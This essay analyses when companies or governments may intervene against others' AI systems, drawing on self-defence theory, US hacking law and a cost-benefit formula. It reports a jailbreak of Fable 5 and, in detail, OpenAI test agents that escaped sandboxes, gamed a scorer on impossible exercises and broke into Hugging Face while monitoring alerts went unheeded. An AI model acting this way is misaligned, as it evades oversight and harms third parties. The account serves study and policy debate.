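# The ethics of unilateral intervention in other parties' AI systems

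## What it means to intervene in someone else's AI system

Unilateral intervention in AI systems occurs when a company or government acts against an AI system that belongs to someone else, without the owner's agreement or clearance from anyone independent. The ethical question is when the danger a system poses to others can justify stopping, limiting or damaging it over the owner's objection. The subject draws on older work on self-defence, preventive war and the regulation of dangerous products.

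A company that switches off its own model is making a decision about its own property. A government that forces the model off overrides the company's decision. In June 2026, US officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the developer Anthropic to withdraw its new model Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. When the talks failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut the model off for every customer. Users would have lost the model either way, but the government's intervention changed who made the decision and who was accountable for the consequences.

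### Models, deployed systems and training runs

Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, define frontier models roughly as the most advanced general-purpose AI models, trained on large bodies of data and usable for many purposes. Such a model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that a frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips. For now, they think, this probably makes large projects visible to other countries and open to sabotage.

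A deployed system consists of a model and the servers, app or programming interface, filters and monitoring used to provide it to users. Several deployed systems can use the same model. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable adds layers that divert or block sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Anthropic reserves the less restricted Mythos for vetted government defenders and research partners.

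An intervener can target a training run, a deployed system, or the model's weights, and the choice matters morally. Halting a training run takes nothing away from users, since nobody relies on the unfinished model yet, but the harm it averts is only a prediction. Shutting down a deployed system cuts off people who depend on it, though by then the danger may be clear. A shutdown also leaves the weights intact, so the owner can restart the system later. Destroying every copy of the weights would force the owner to train the model again.

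### The definitions and some borderline cases

An intervention is an act meant to stop, limit, alter or degrade an AI system that belongs to another party. It is unilateral when the intervener acts without the owner's consent and without approval from a body independent of the intervener. It is safety-motivated when the intervener acts at least partly to prevent the system from harming others.

The word "meant" refers to intention, which is what the agent sets out to bring about. An electricity company whose power cut unintentionally takes down a data centre has therefore not intervened. Motive, the agent's reason for wanting the result, matters only for the term "safety-motivated", and the words "at least partly" allow for an intervener who also stands to profit.

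Suppose that researchers at one company find a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in a rival's model and publish their findings. If they describe the weakness so that the rival will fix it, they are not intervening, because they have supplied information and left every decision about the system to its owner. If they release working prompts on launch day, hoping to force the rival to pull the product, they do intend to limit the system, and they are using the threat of misuse by strangers to pressure its owner. The two acts can look similar from outside, and the best evidence for telling them apart is probably whether the researchers told the owner first and whether they withheld the working prompts.

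Someone who reports the flaw to a regulator leaves the regulator to decide whether to act. Amazon seems to have done something like this before the June order. According to Politico's account, as relayed by Financial Express, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, and the company took its concerns to senior officials. It remains unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request, and that determines whether its report was an intervention. Answering a government's question is advice, but volunteering a finding to get another firm's product off the market is a mild intervention, because the company intends to limit that product. Such a report is not yet unilateral, because nothing happens to the model until somebody independent of the reporter approves. How much protection this gives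 depends on how well the regulator checks the report, and an official who acts without testing it adds little.

The hardest case is a state that acts under its own law against a firm in its own territory. Such an act can still be unilateral, although many people would simply call it government and reserve "unilateral" for lawless acts. The owner has not consented, and a lawful act may still lack independent approval. Legislators who pass a statute approve a class of orders in advance, but they do not examine whether a particular model is currently dangerous enough to justify one. An executive department therefore acts unilaterally when it issues an order on its own finding. The Commerce Department did this in June when it sent the letter to Anthropic, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The same order would not have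 been unilateral if a court had needed to approve it beforehand.

In November 2026, California's government proposed combining unilateral action with court review. State officials could halt a model at once, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the recommendations, citing the Anadolu news agency. An order to halt a model would be unilateral for the hours or days before a judge ruled on it. Calling an intervention unilateral doesn't imply that it is wrong. Firefighters also act unilaterally when they break down a door without the consent of the owner or a court.

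### A scale of means

The table arranges the means of intervention from mild to severe.

| Means | Who can do it | Who bears the cost | Can the intervener undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing service | Suppliers of chips, cloud computing or models; large customers | The owner, and users who have no substitute | Yes, by resuming business |
| Reporting a danger | Anyone who knows of it, employees included | Mostly the owner; the reporter, if the report proves false | Only in part: officials cannot unlearn it |
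| Binding orders | A state, over firms within its legal reach | The owner and all users, including those abroad | Yes, though lost time and trust remain |
| Corrupting what a rival copies | The developer whose model the rival copies | The rival, the rival's users, sometimes honest customers | Hardly: the rival has to find the bad data and retrain |
| Cyber sabotage | States and skilled intruders | The owner, and anyone who shares the network or the software | Partly, where clean backups exist |
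| Physical attack | States and armed groups | The owner, bystanders, every customer of the site | Buildings, slowly; lives and lost data, never |

Refusing service is a mild intervention because the intervener withholds only what belongs to it. A customer can do the same by refusing to use a product. National Herald's *US bars government agencies from using China's DeepSeek AI tools* reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer's products from government devices. The department said it was worried that sensitive data would end up in China. An agency that protects its own data on its own machines barely intervenes in DeepSeek's system, which keeps running for everyone else. The notice also covered tools that third parties build with DeepSeek's technology, which extends the pressure beyond the agencies by giving those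 suppliers a reason to drop DeepSeek altogether.

How much a report harms the system's owner depends a good deal on who can read it. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, exempts from public-records requests both incident reports sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services and employees' protected reports. This confidentiality keeps attackers from using the reports as instructions, and it is the main reason to treat reporting as a milder intervention than publication. Speed also matters. The experts who advised California on its November proposals want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

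The difference between a binding order and a request is a matter of degree. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that US officials asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a request still carries some pressure when it comes from a government that has just imposed controls on a competitor. An order is at least easy to reverse. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. In California, the shutdown power would apply only when a company refused to contain its own system, so an order would be a backup to the company's own off switch.

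A rival can copy a developer's model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A developer that suspects copying can slip errors into those outputs to corrupt the copy, a method that, unlike refusing service, relies on deceit. The rival's customers then get a worse product without knowing why, and so may the developer's own honest customers if it mistakes them for copiers.

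Cyber sabotage means breaking into the owner's computers to spoil a training run, delete weights or disable the machines. It is the most prominent means of intervention in proposals for deterrence between states, especially Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Barnett and Scher list its effectiveness and the risk of escalation among their open research questions.

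There is now some evidence about the consequences of physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The disruption spread to several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The attacks were not motivated by safety, but they show the effects such an attack can have regardless of motive. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it hosted US military workloads, a claim on which AWS declined to comment.

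Early estimates of the damage from the Iranian strikes on AWS data centres were too optimistic. In the first days, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, and AWS reported progress with recovery in the Emirates. By September the facilities were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and some customers had lost their data for good, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Anyone planning a "limited" strike on a data centre should expect to misjudge how much damage it will do. The strike may also harm other customers more than its target, because an AI developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere, while a small firm that stored its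 records in one region may have no other copy.

The scale ranks kinds of act by their force and by how hard they are to reverse, not by total harm. A mild act that affects many people can do more damage overall than a severe act that affects few. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order recalled a model in use by "hundreds of millions of people". That is presumably far more than lost service in the Gulf.

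### Three relations between intervener and owner

The same act can call for a different moral judgment depending on who does it to whom.

A state that acts against a company in its own territory has recognised authority over it, and the company can challenge the action. Anthropic, for example, sued over earlier federal measures that followed a dispute about military uses of its models. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another. Where the courts are weak, the company's position is much worse. Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, in CNA's *Can America avoid a 'Jack Ma moment'?*, recall that Chinese authorities cancelled Ant Group's public offering in 2020 after its co-founder Jack Ma criticised regulators, then regulated the whole technology sector harshly. Venture funding in China then collapsed.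 That slump surely had several causes, but the episode suggests that punishing one firm can hurt others that did nothing.

When a state moves against a foreign project, the project's owner cannot vote in that state's elections and usually has no court that both sides accept. The target's government may also respond with force. The situation is very different when governments consent. Barnett and Scher contrast an internationally coordinated halt, in which states agree to restrict dangerous AI work, with a US national project that would seek unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt, but high under the national project and in a world where states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who openly favour the halt, but an agreed restriction seems unlikely to provoke more retaliation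 than an imposed one.

No company has public authority over another. A company may stop selling to a rival, publish research about it or complain to a regulator, as any citizen may. Breaking into the rival's servers is a crime in most countries, however dangerous the rival's model is. A company that weakens a competitor also tends to gain customers, so its claim to be acting for safety needs more support than its own word.

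Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. The US government directed the June order at a US company, but the order also took the model away from people in Britain. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty, am.ee reported. A company can also act through a state by giving it a well-timed warning.

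### The presumption against intervening

Some reasons to lean against intervention apply before anyone looks at the facts of a case. One is that owners have the right to decide when to switch off their property. This reason is rather weak on its own, because no property right extends to endangering other people, and the intervener's whole claim is that the system endangers them.

Users' reliance on the system carries more weight, since they did nothing to create the danger. When Fable 5 became unavailable, running sessions ended in errors and requests from other companies' software failed. Anthropic's other models still worked, which limited the harm. A hospital that had built its records system on a model with no near substitute would have fared worse, so users' reliance matters more when they have fewer alternatives.

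Sovereignty protects AI projects in other countries from foreign intervention. A state's claim to govern its own territory has some force because, at least in many countries, the people who live there have some say over their own rulers and none over a foreign intervener. The argument is weaker where people have no say over their rulers either.

The owner also usually knows the system best. It has run the tests, sees the logs, and knows which other safeguards stand behind the one that failed. Anthropic said that its own teams, government bodies and outside organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and it disputed that the reported flaw was significant. Amazon's researchers reportedly still got past those safeguards. The owner may also have the most to lose by admitting a danger. Its knowledge is therefore a good reason to ask it first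 and demand its data, but not to accept its conclusions.

These considerations support placing the burden of proof on the intervener. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An intervention sets back people who have a claim against such treatment, and it does so whether or not the feared harm would ever have come.
2. Whoever overrides such a claim owes those people a justification.
3. The intervener chooses the time and the means, and holds the evidence that prompted the act.
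4. So the intervener must produce that evidence, and where it leaves serious doubt about the danger, the doubt counts in favour of leaving the system alone.

The second step also applies to the owner. A developer that releases a dangerous system exposes strangers to a risk they never accepted, so it should have to show that the system is safe, just as we require drug makers to do before they sell a medicine. But the developer owes that duty to a public authority that holds every developer to the same rule. An outsider who finds the developer's proof inadequate may not act on that opinion, just as a drug company may not burn down a competitor's factory because the competitor skipped its trials.

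California's proposals would place burdens on both AI developers and the officials who want to intervene. Developers would have to meet state standards and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). To order an emergency halt, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that would suffice and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The state legislature has not yet enacted any of these proposals.

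An intervener's burden of justification should depend on the means it uses. A supplier that declines to renew a contract owes its customer little explanation. A state that destroys a data centre cannot undo the damage if its evidence turns out to be wrong, so it needs far stronger evidence before it acts.

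## Defending oneself or others against an AI system that is already causing harm

An intervener can meet its burden of proof most easily while the harm is happening. Nobody has to predict whether the system will become dangerous, and its victims can usually show what it has done to them. The case for intervening then rests on the ordinary right to defend oneself and other people:

1. The AI system is doing serious harm, or is about to, to people who have a right not to suffer it.
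2. The system's owner is responsible enough for the threat to be liable to defensive harm, which means that the owner has lost the right not to be harmed in averting it.
3. The intervention is necessary, because no less harmful means would avert the threat about as well.
4. The intervention is proportionate, because the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it averts.
5. This intervener may act, instead of leaving the matter to the owner or the police.
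6. So this intervener may stop the system without the owner's consent.

One objection to the first premise is that the right of self-defence developed around threats to life, whereas an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools) may break into a company and take only data and passwords. This objection is strong against a violent response but weaker against an intervention that only switches off a machine. In that case the threat and the response both concern property, and people may generally use moderate force to protect what they own, though a minor theft still justifies only a minor intervention.

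### Whether a careful but unlucky developer is liable

Philosophers disagree most about the second premise. Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), imagines a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully. A freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing it up with her inside. McMahan holds that the driver is liable even though she did nothing wrong, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone, and the pedestrian made no comparable choice. If one of them has to die, he thinks it fairer that the person who took the risk should. On this responsibility account, a man whom the wind hurls at a bystander is not liable, because he made no choice that led to the threat.

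Other philosophers think a person must be at fault to be liable to defensive killing. Kimberly Ferzan, for example, argues that people become liable through culpable aggression. Millions of people drive just as carefully as McMahan's driver, and it seems harsh that she should lose her right to life through bad luck alone. McMahan can answer that somebody has to bear the bad luck, and that the pedestrian has a slightly better claim to escape it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such a small difference in responsibility can determine who dies.

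Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computers. It cuts the test machines off from the internet, repairs every flaw it knows about and has staff watch the logs. The model escapes through an undiscovered flaw and starts copying another company's files. On McMahan's account the developer is liable, because it chose to run software that could attack other people's computers and could foresee some risk of escape. On a fault account it is not liable, so a victim that wiped the developer's servers would infringe the rights of an innocent owner. The victim could defend the act only as the lesser evil, and the harm averted would have to be much greater than the damage done.

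The responsibility account is more plausible for this developer than for the driver, because the driver would lose her life, while the developer would lose some machines and perhaps a few weeks of work. The developer also expects to profit from its tests while strangers bear part of the risk. The choice between the accounts matters much less if the developer was careless, since most people who require fault would count serious negligence as fault. Under either account, a third party is not liable merely because the agents have hijacked its computer.

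### Necessity, proportionality and the right to act

A company under attack can nearly always do something milder than break into another party's computers, such as fixing the vulnerability, cancelling the stolen passwords or telephoning the owner. These measures make breaking in unnecessary only if they would work about as well and soon enough. Passwords take time to replace, and the owner may not answer the phone. Whether breaking in is necessary therefore depends on how fast the attack is moving and what the company has already tried.

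The main objection to the fourth premise is that a defender who intervenes in an unfamiliar network can't see what else depends on the machine they switch off. The defender can partly meet this objection by choosing an act that would do little damage if mistaken, such as blocking one connection for an hour rather than erasing a disk.

One objection to the fifth premise is that stopping criminals is the state's job, and that a company which appoints itself as police is accountable to nobody. But defending people has never been the state's job alone. A passer-by may pull an attacker off a stranger if no police officer is at hand. This permission ends when the police can take over in time, and it also depends on the victim's wishes. For example, a company that has discovered an intruder may want to leave it alone for a day to learn what it has taken, and an outsider who knocked the intruder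 offline would prevent that.

### Eco-sabotage as defence of others

Environmental philosophers have argued about defensive sabotage for decades. Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, starts from the claim that anyone may destroy an attacker's weapon to protect themselves or someone else. He argues that destroying machinery that threatens people's basic rights can also be literally an act of defence. He adapts his conditions from just war theory, which addresses when war is permissible. The saboteur needs a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, and the act must be necessary, proportionate, and aimed only at property, never at people.

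Manson adds that the saboteur must defend a value that nobody may legitimately reject, such as the right to life. This condition is meant to answer the democratic objection that someone who sabotages a lawful business seems to force a private moral view on fellow citizens who settled the matter by vote. He thinks a defence of animals' right to life often fails this test, because people reasonably disagree about whether animals have one.

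Manson's two main American examples differ in their methods. In 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya admitted burning machinery and damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline. An activist group put the damage at around $6 million and the delay at two months, and courts sentenced the women to eight and six years in prison. The Valve Turners, five activists who acted in 2016, warned pipeline operators before closing the emergency valves on four pipelines. They damaged little except the chains on the valves and planned to argue in court that their act was necessary. Manson thinks a case can be made for Reznicek and Montoya, but he prefers the Valve Turners' approach.

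The step from weapons to machinery carries over well to AI systems, because a server running an attack is more like a weapon than a pipeline is. It is hard to trace any particular death to one pipeline, and Manson has to work to show that stopping one accomplishes anything. Switching off an agent that is copying passwords ends the copying from that machine. The democratic objection is also somewhat weaker, since no legislature has approved the break-in, but it still applies to the intervener's methods when police and courts are available.

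Manson's rule about property protects people less well when the target is a computer. Damaging a server can destroy the records of many strangers, as happened to customers in the Gulf strikes, whereas a section of pipe serves one operator. A pipeline's owner is also easy to identify, and closing a valve stops the oil, but an attacker can hide behind other people's machines and restart a copy of its agent elsewhere. Manson partly answers the objection that sabotage is futile by treating a single act as part of a long campaign. A company defending itself cannot use that answer, because a campaign would continue after the attack on the company had stopped.

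Manson's conditions do not include the owner's liability. He can omit it where human lives are at stake and the saboteur damages only property, because saving lives can outweigh even an innocent owner's property rights. A company that has lost data cannot point to such a large benefit, so it has to show that the owner is liable, which first requires knowing who the owner is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

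In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws in a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report.

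| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in a training run reach the internet through a security flaw. An OpenAI team notices unauthorised access around this time. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about ExploitGym agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server and shuts the server down. |
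| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents begin to reach the internet through a different flaw. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source. |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to Hugging Face and stops the test. |
| July 25 | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model. |

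Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that an error in the test had made impossible, and were looking for ways to fool the scoring program. The researchers delegated much of their reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall scale.

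The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, in a timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company inferred that the agents were trying to steal the exercises' solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A victim that misreads an attacker's aim can still see that it is under attack, but it may wrongly predict what the attacker will do next.

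OpenAI does not fit the example of the careful but unlucky developer very well. It was unlucky in that nobody had known about the flaw through which its agents escaped in July. But the agents had reached the internet before, and OpenAI had seen them take over an internal server only days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On this evidence the company was probably negligent, although it never intended the attack. If so, it is liable on McMahan's account and on most accounts that require fault.

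Even so, Hugging Face had no good case for breaking into OpenAI's systems in return, because it could respond to the attack without entering anyone else's computers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and did work in hours that would usually take days.

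Cutting off the attackers' command channel is the clearest example of a milder measure that would have worked. The agents controlled the captured machines partly by posting instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face could have deleted the dataset or blocked the accounts using it. The agents might have found another channel, but OpenAI could also have lost one server and continued from another. Breaking into OpenAI therefore offered little extra protection.

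Until July 20 Hugging Face also didn't know that OpenAI was the source. The agents had routed part of the attack through an application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. They had stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account at another company. If Hugging Face had traced the attack and disabled whatever it found, it would probably have disrupted these bystanders first. Its investigation did turn up the name of an OpenAI server, but a server named in an attack log can belong to another victim.

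OpenAI was equally unaware, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection only three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI learned that the credentials had already been revoked. The exchange led OpenAI to the source within a day, and it began shutting down the test. A counter-attack would have been slower and might have destroyed the files that revealed the connection.

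If Hugging Face had known for certain on July 12 that the agents were OpenAI's, that its own measures were failing and that nobody at OpenAI would answer, it could have been justified in cutting the agents' internet connection, provided it could do so without affecting anything else. It would still have had no defensive reason to read OpenAI's research files or delete the model. By July 16 the break-in had ended, and retaliating for it would not have been defence.

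### Perplexity and the exposed server

The search company Perplexity had much better information about its attacker in November 2026. An unknown operator had set an AI agent to steal credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers AI models from several developers. The operator created the first accounts on Perplexity between October 24 and 28, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). At its peak on November 2, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says its controls blocked every attempt.

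While the attack was still going on, Perplexity's security team traced and scanned a server the attacker was using. The attacker had left more than 10,000 publicly readable files there, and the files showed that the agent was also attacking two other companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes both attacks. At one company, the agent found a carelessly deleted access token and used it to take control of a customer's workspace. At the other, it installed a program that contacted the attacker about 1,000 times in 15 hours and collected stored passwords.

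NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned both companies on November 4, while the intrusions were under way. Perplexity also tightened its own defences and later published an account of the attack. The press reports do not mention any attempt to disable the server, delete its files or take over the agent. Reading files that any visitor to a server can open is a slight intrusion at most, and here it allowed Perplexity to alert two victims.

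Disabling the server would have been easier to defend than anything Hugging Face could have done to OpenAI. The operator was liable on either account because it had deliberately directed the agent to steal credentials. Two companies were being harmed, and Perplexity had strong evidence of this from the attacker's own files. Shutting the server down might have interrupted the password theft hours before the victims could respond.

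The main obstacle to justifying a shutdown of the server is necessity. Perplexity's controls were holding, so it did not need to disable anything to protect itself. The other companies could remove the intruder once they knew about it, so Perplexity had to warn them first. A shutdown was also unlikely to succeed. NDTV Profit reports Perplexity's view that the server was almost certainly part of a larger operation, in which case the operator could have moved the work elsewhere. Shutting it down would have alerted the operator and might have cost investigators the files. The server could also have belonged to an innocent business that the operator had hacked.

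Disabling the server would therefore not have been justified on November 4. The judgment could have been different if neither victim had answered and the agent had been about to do something irreversible, such as erasing a hospital's records. Perplexity would then have had reason to ask the company hosting the server to disconnect it. If the host also did not respond, a brief interruption that preserved the files could have been morally permissible, though it might well have been a crime.

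### Hacking back under US law

"Hacking back" means entering or damaging an attacker's computers in response to an attack. It is generally illegal for private parties in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one by sending it harmful code. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but makes no exception for victims who do these things to an attacker's computer.

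Congress kept this line in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, or on other people's with consent. The law excluded measures that would destroy or substantially harm a third party's system or give the defender unauthorised access to it. The Justice Department also advises victims not to enter or damage another system, even if it appears to be involved in the attack. A defendant could try to plead necessity, as the Valve Turners planned to do, but could not count on a court accepting it.

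People who want to loosen the law point out that attackers move faster than the police. Hugging Face reported its attack to law enforcement, yet the two companies identified the source by comparing their own findings. Victims often have the most recent evidence, and an attacker in another country may have little to fear from prosecution. Perplexity's quick warning to two strangers shows how useful a private company can be when it looks beyond its own network. Because Perplexity helped by reading and warning, its example supports a freedom to investigate more strongly than a freedom to disable.

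The main argument against a change is the risk of hitting the wrong target. An attacker can leave evidence that points to someone else, and even genuine evidence often leads to hijacked machines. The operator who attacked Perplexity sent traffic through roughly 290 proxies, some on residential connections. A company that struck back at those addresses could have knocked households offline without affecting the operator. If the target belonged to a foreign government, its retaliation might harm people who had no part in the decision to strike. Supporters can reply that a law could punish companies for careless mistakes, but compensation afterward does little for a hospital that loses its systems during an emergency.

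The most developed attempt to change the law was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Congress passed neither version. The bill would have given victims a defence against criminal charges, but not against civil lawsuits, if they notified the FBI before entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. On an intermediary's machine, they could have done only the reconnaissance needed to trace the attacker. Under such a law, Hugging Face could perhaps have looked through the hijacked application on Modal, but not shut it down.

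In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals. It would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privately owned warships. The House had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Under the bill, the president rather than the victim would decide whether to authorize an attack, but the president would not be independent of the government's interests. The bill would also not help a US company attacked by another US company's AI agents.

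Companies can lawfully disrupt an attacker's machines if a judge approves. Since 2010, Microsoft has repeatedly filed civil lawsuits to obtain court orders against the internet domains that criminals use to control hijacked computers. A judge independent of Microsoft examines the evidence and can act before the criminals learn of the case. Preparing such a lawsuit usually takes far longer than the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face, so this approach works better against a lasting criminal operation than against a sudden attack.

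## How to judge whether an intervention does more harm than it prevents

Hugging Face and Perplexity could see the attacks in their own logs. An intervener who acts before any harm occurs can only estimate what a system will do, and has to compare that estimate with damage the intervention is certain to cause. A short formula shows which estimates matter most.

Let *p* be the chance that the system causes a harm of size *H* if everyone leaves it alone, and let *e* be the share of that risk that the intervention removes. The intervener can then expect to prevent *p·e·H*. Against this stands *C*, the harm that the intervention is sure to cause, such as lost work and interrupted services. The owner or its government may also retaliate, with a chance of *q* and at a cost of *R*. So:

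net benefit = *p·e·H* − *C* − *q·R*

Net harm is the same figure with the sign reversed. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even chance:

*p\** = (*C* + *q·R*) / (*e·H*)

If the chance of disaster is below the threshold *p\**, the intervener should expect to do more harm than it prevents. All the harms have to be measured in one unit, which requires deciding, for example, roughly how many weeks without a hospital's software would be as bad as one death.

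Suppose that *H* = 1000, *e* = 0.3, *C* = 20, *q* = 0.05 and *R* = 400. These numbers, like the others in this section's calculations, are illustrative and don't estimate the danger of any real system. The expected harm from retaliation is *qR* = 20, and adding *C* brings the total to 40. If the disaster were otherwise certain, the intervention would prevent an expected harm of *eH* = 300. The break-even chance of disaster is therefore 40/300, or about 0.13.

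That threshold is quite sensitive to two of the assumptions. If another developer fills the gap and *e* falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.40. If *e* stays at 0.3 but harm the intervener does counts three times as much as harm it fails to prevent, *C* becomes 60 and the threshold is 0.27. With both changes, the threshold is 0.80.

The formula compares intervening with doing nothing, which is the same baseline McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* uses for proportionality. An intervention can pass this test and still be unnecessary.

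### Replacement by other developers

Interveners can easily overestimate *e* by assuming that stopping the system stops the risk. But the danger usually comes from an ability that several developers may have or be close to having.

The June order against Fable 5 raised this problem. Anthropic said the jailbreak it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing about those vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and officials may have feared more than the demonstration showed. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter contained no specific details of its concern, so the company would have been unable to check what the order was supposed to achieve.

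Substitutes also reduce *C*, since users who can switch to another model lose less. If *e* falls to 0.1 and *C* falls from 20 to 5, the break-even chance is 0.25 rather than 0.40. A developer therefore can't easily argue both that its customers have nowhere else to go and that its rivals offer all the same abilities. The case for intervening is strongest when a model's everyday uses are easy to replace but its dangerous ability is rare.

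A delay can be useful even when a rival is sure to catch up. If software companies use three extra months to repair flaws that a model would have exploited, the intervention permanently removes some risk, whereas it only postpones the harm if nobody uses the time.

### False alarms

An intervener rarely knows *p* directly. More often it has a test result, and when dangerous projects are rare, most of the projects that even a good test flags can be safe. Suppose that 5% of projects are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1000 projects, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. The probability that a flagged project is dangerous is therefore 45/140, or about 0.32.

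| Assumptions | Break-even chance | Does a flagged project (0.32) reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.13 | Yes |
| Harm done by the intervener counts three times | 0.27 | Yes, narrowly |
| Another developer fills most of the gap | 0.40 | No |
| Both changes | 0.80 | No |

The comparison assumes that a dangerous project will definitely cause *H* if left alone. If it has only an even chance of doing so, *p* is 0.16 and passes only the first row. The result also depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. If they make up 1% of all projects instead of 5%, a flagged project has only a 0.08 probability of being dangerous, and the intervener should leave it alone in every row.

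A second test can help a lot. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a project that fails both has a 0.81 probability of being dangerous. But two laboratories that try the same prompts on the same model will probably make the same mistakes, so the second result may add little.

How many false alarms an intervener can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) studied proposals to fight computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, by releasing other worms. They reported that the best detection systems still raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. That rate is tolerable if each alarm only sends an administrator an email, but it could cause a catastrophe if each alarm automatically triggers the release of a worm.

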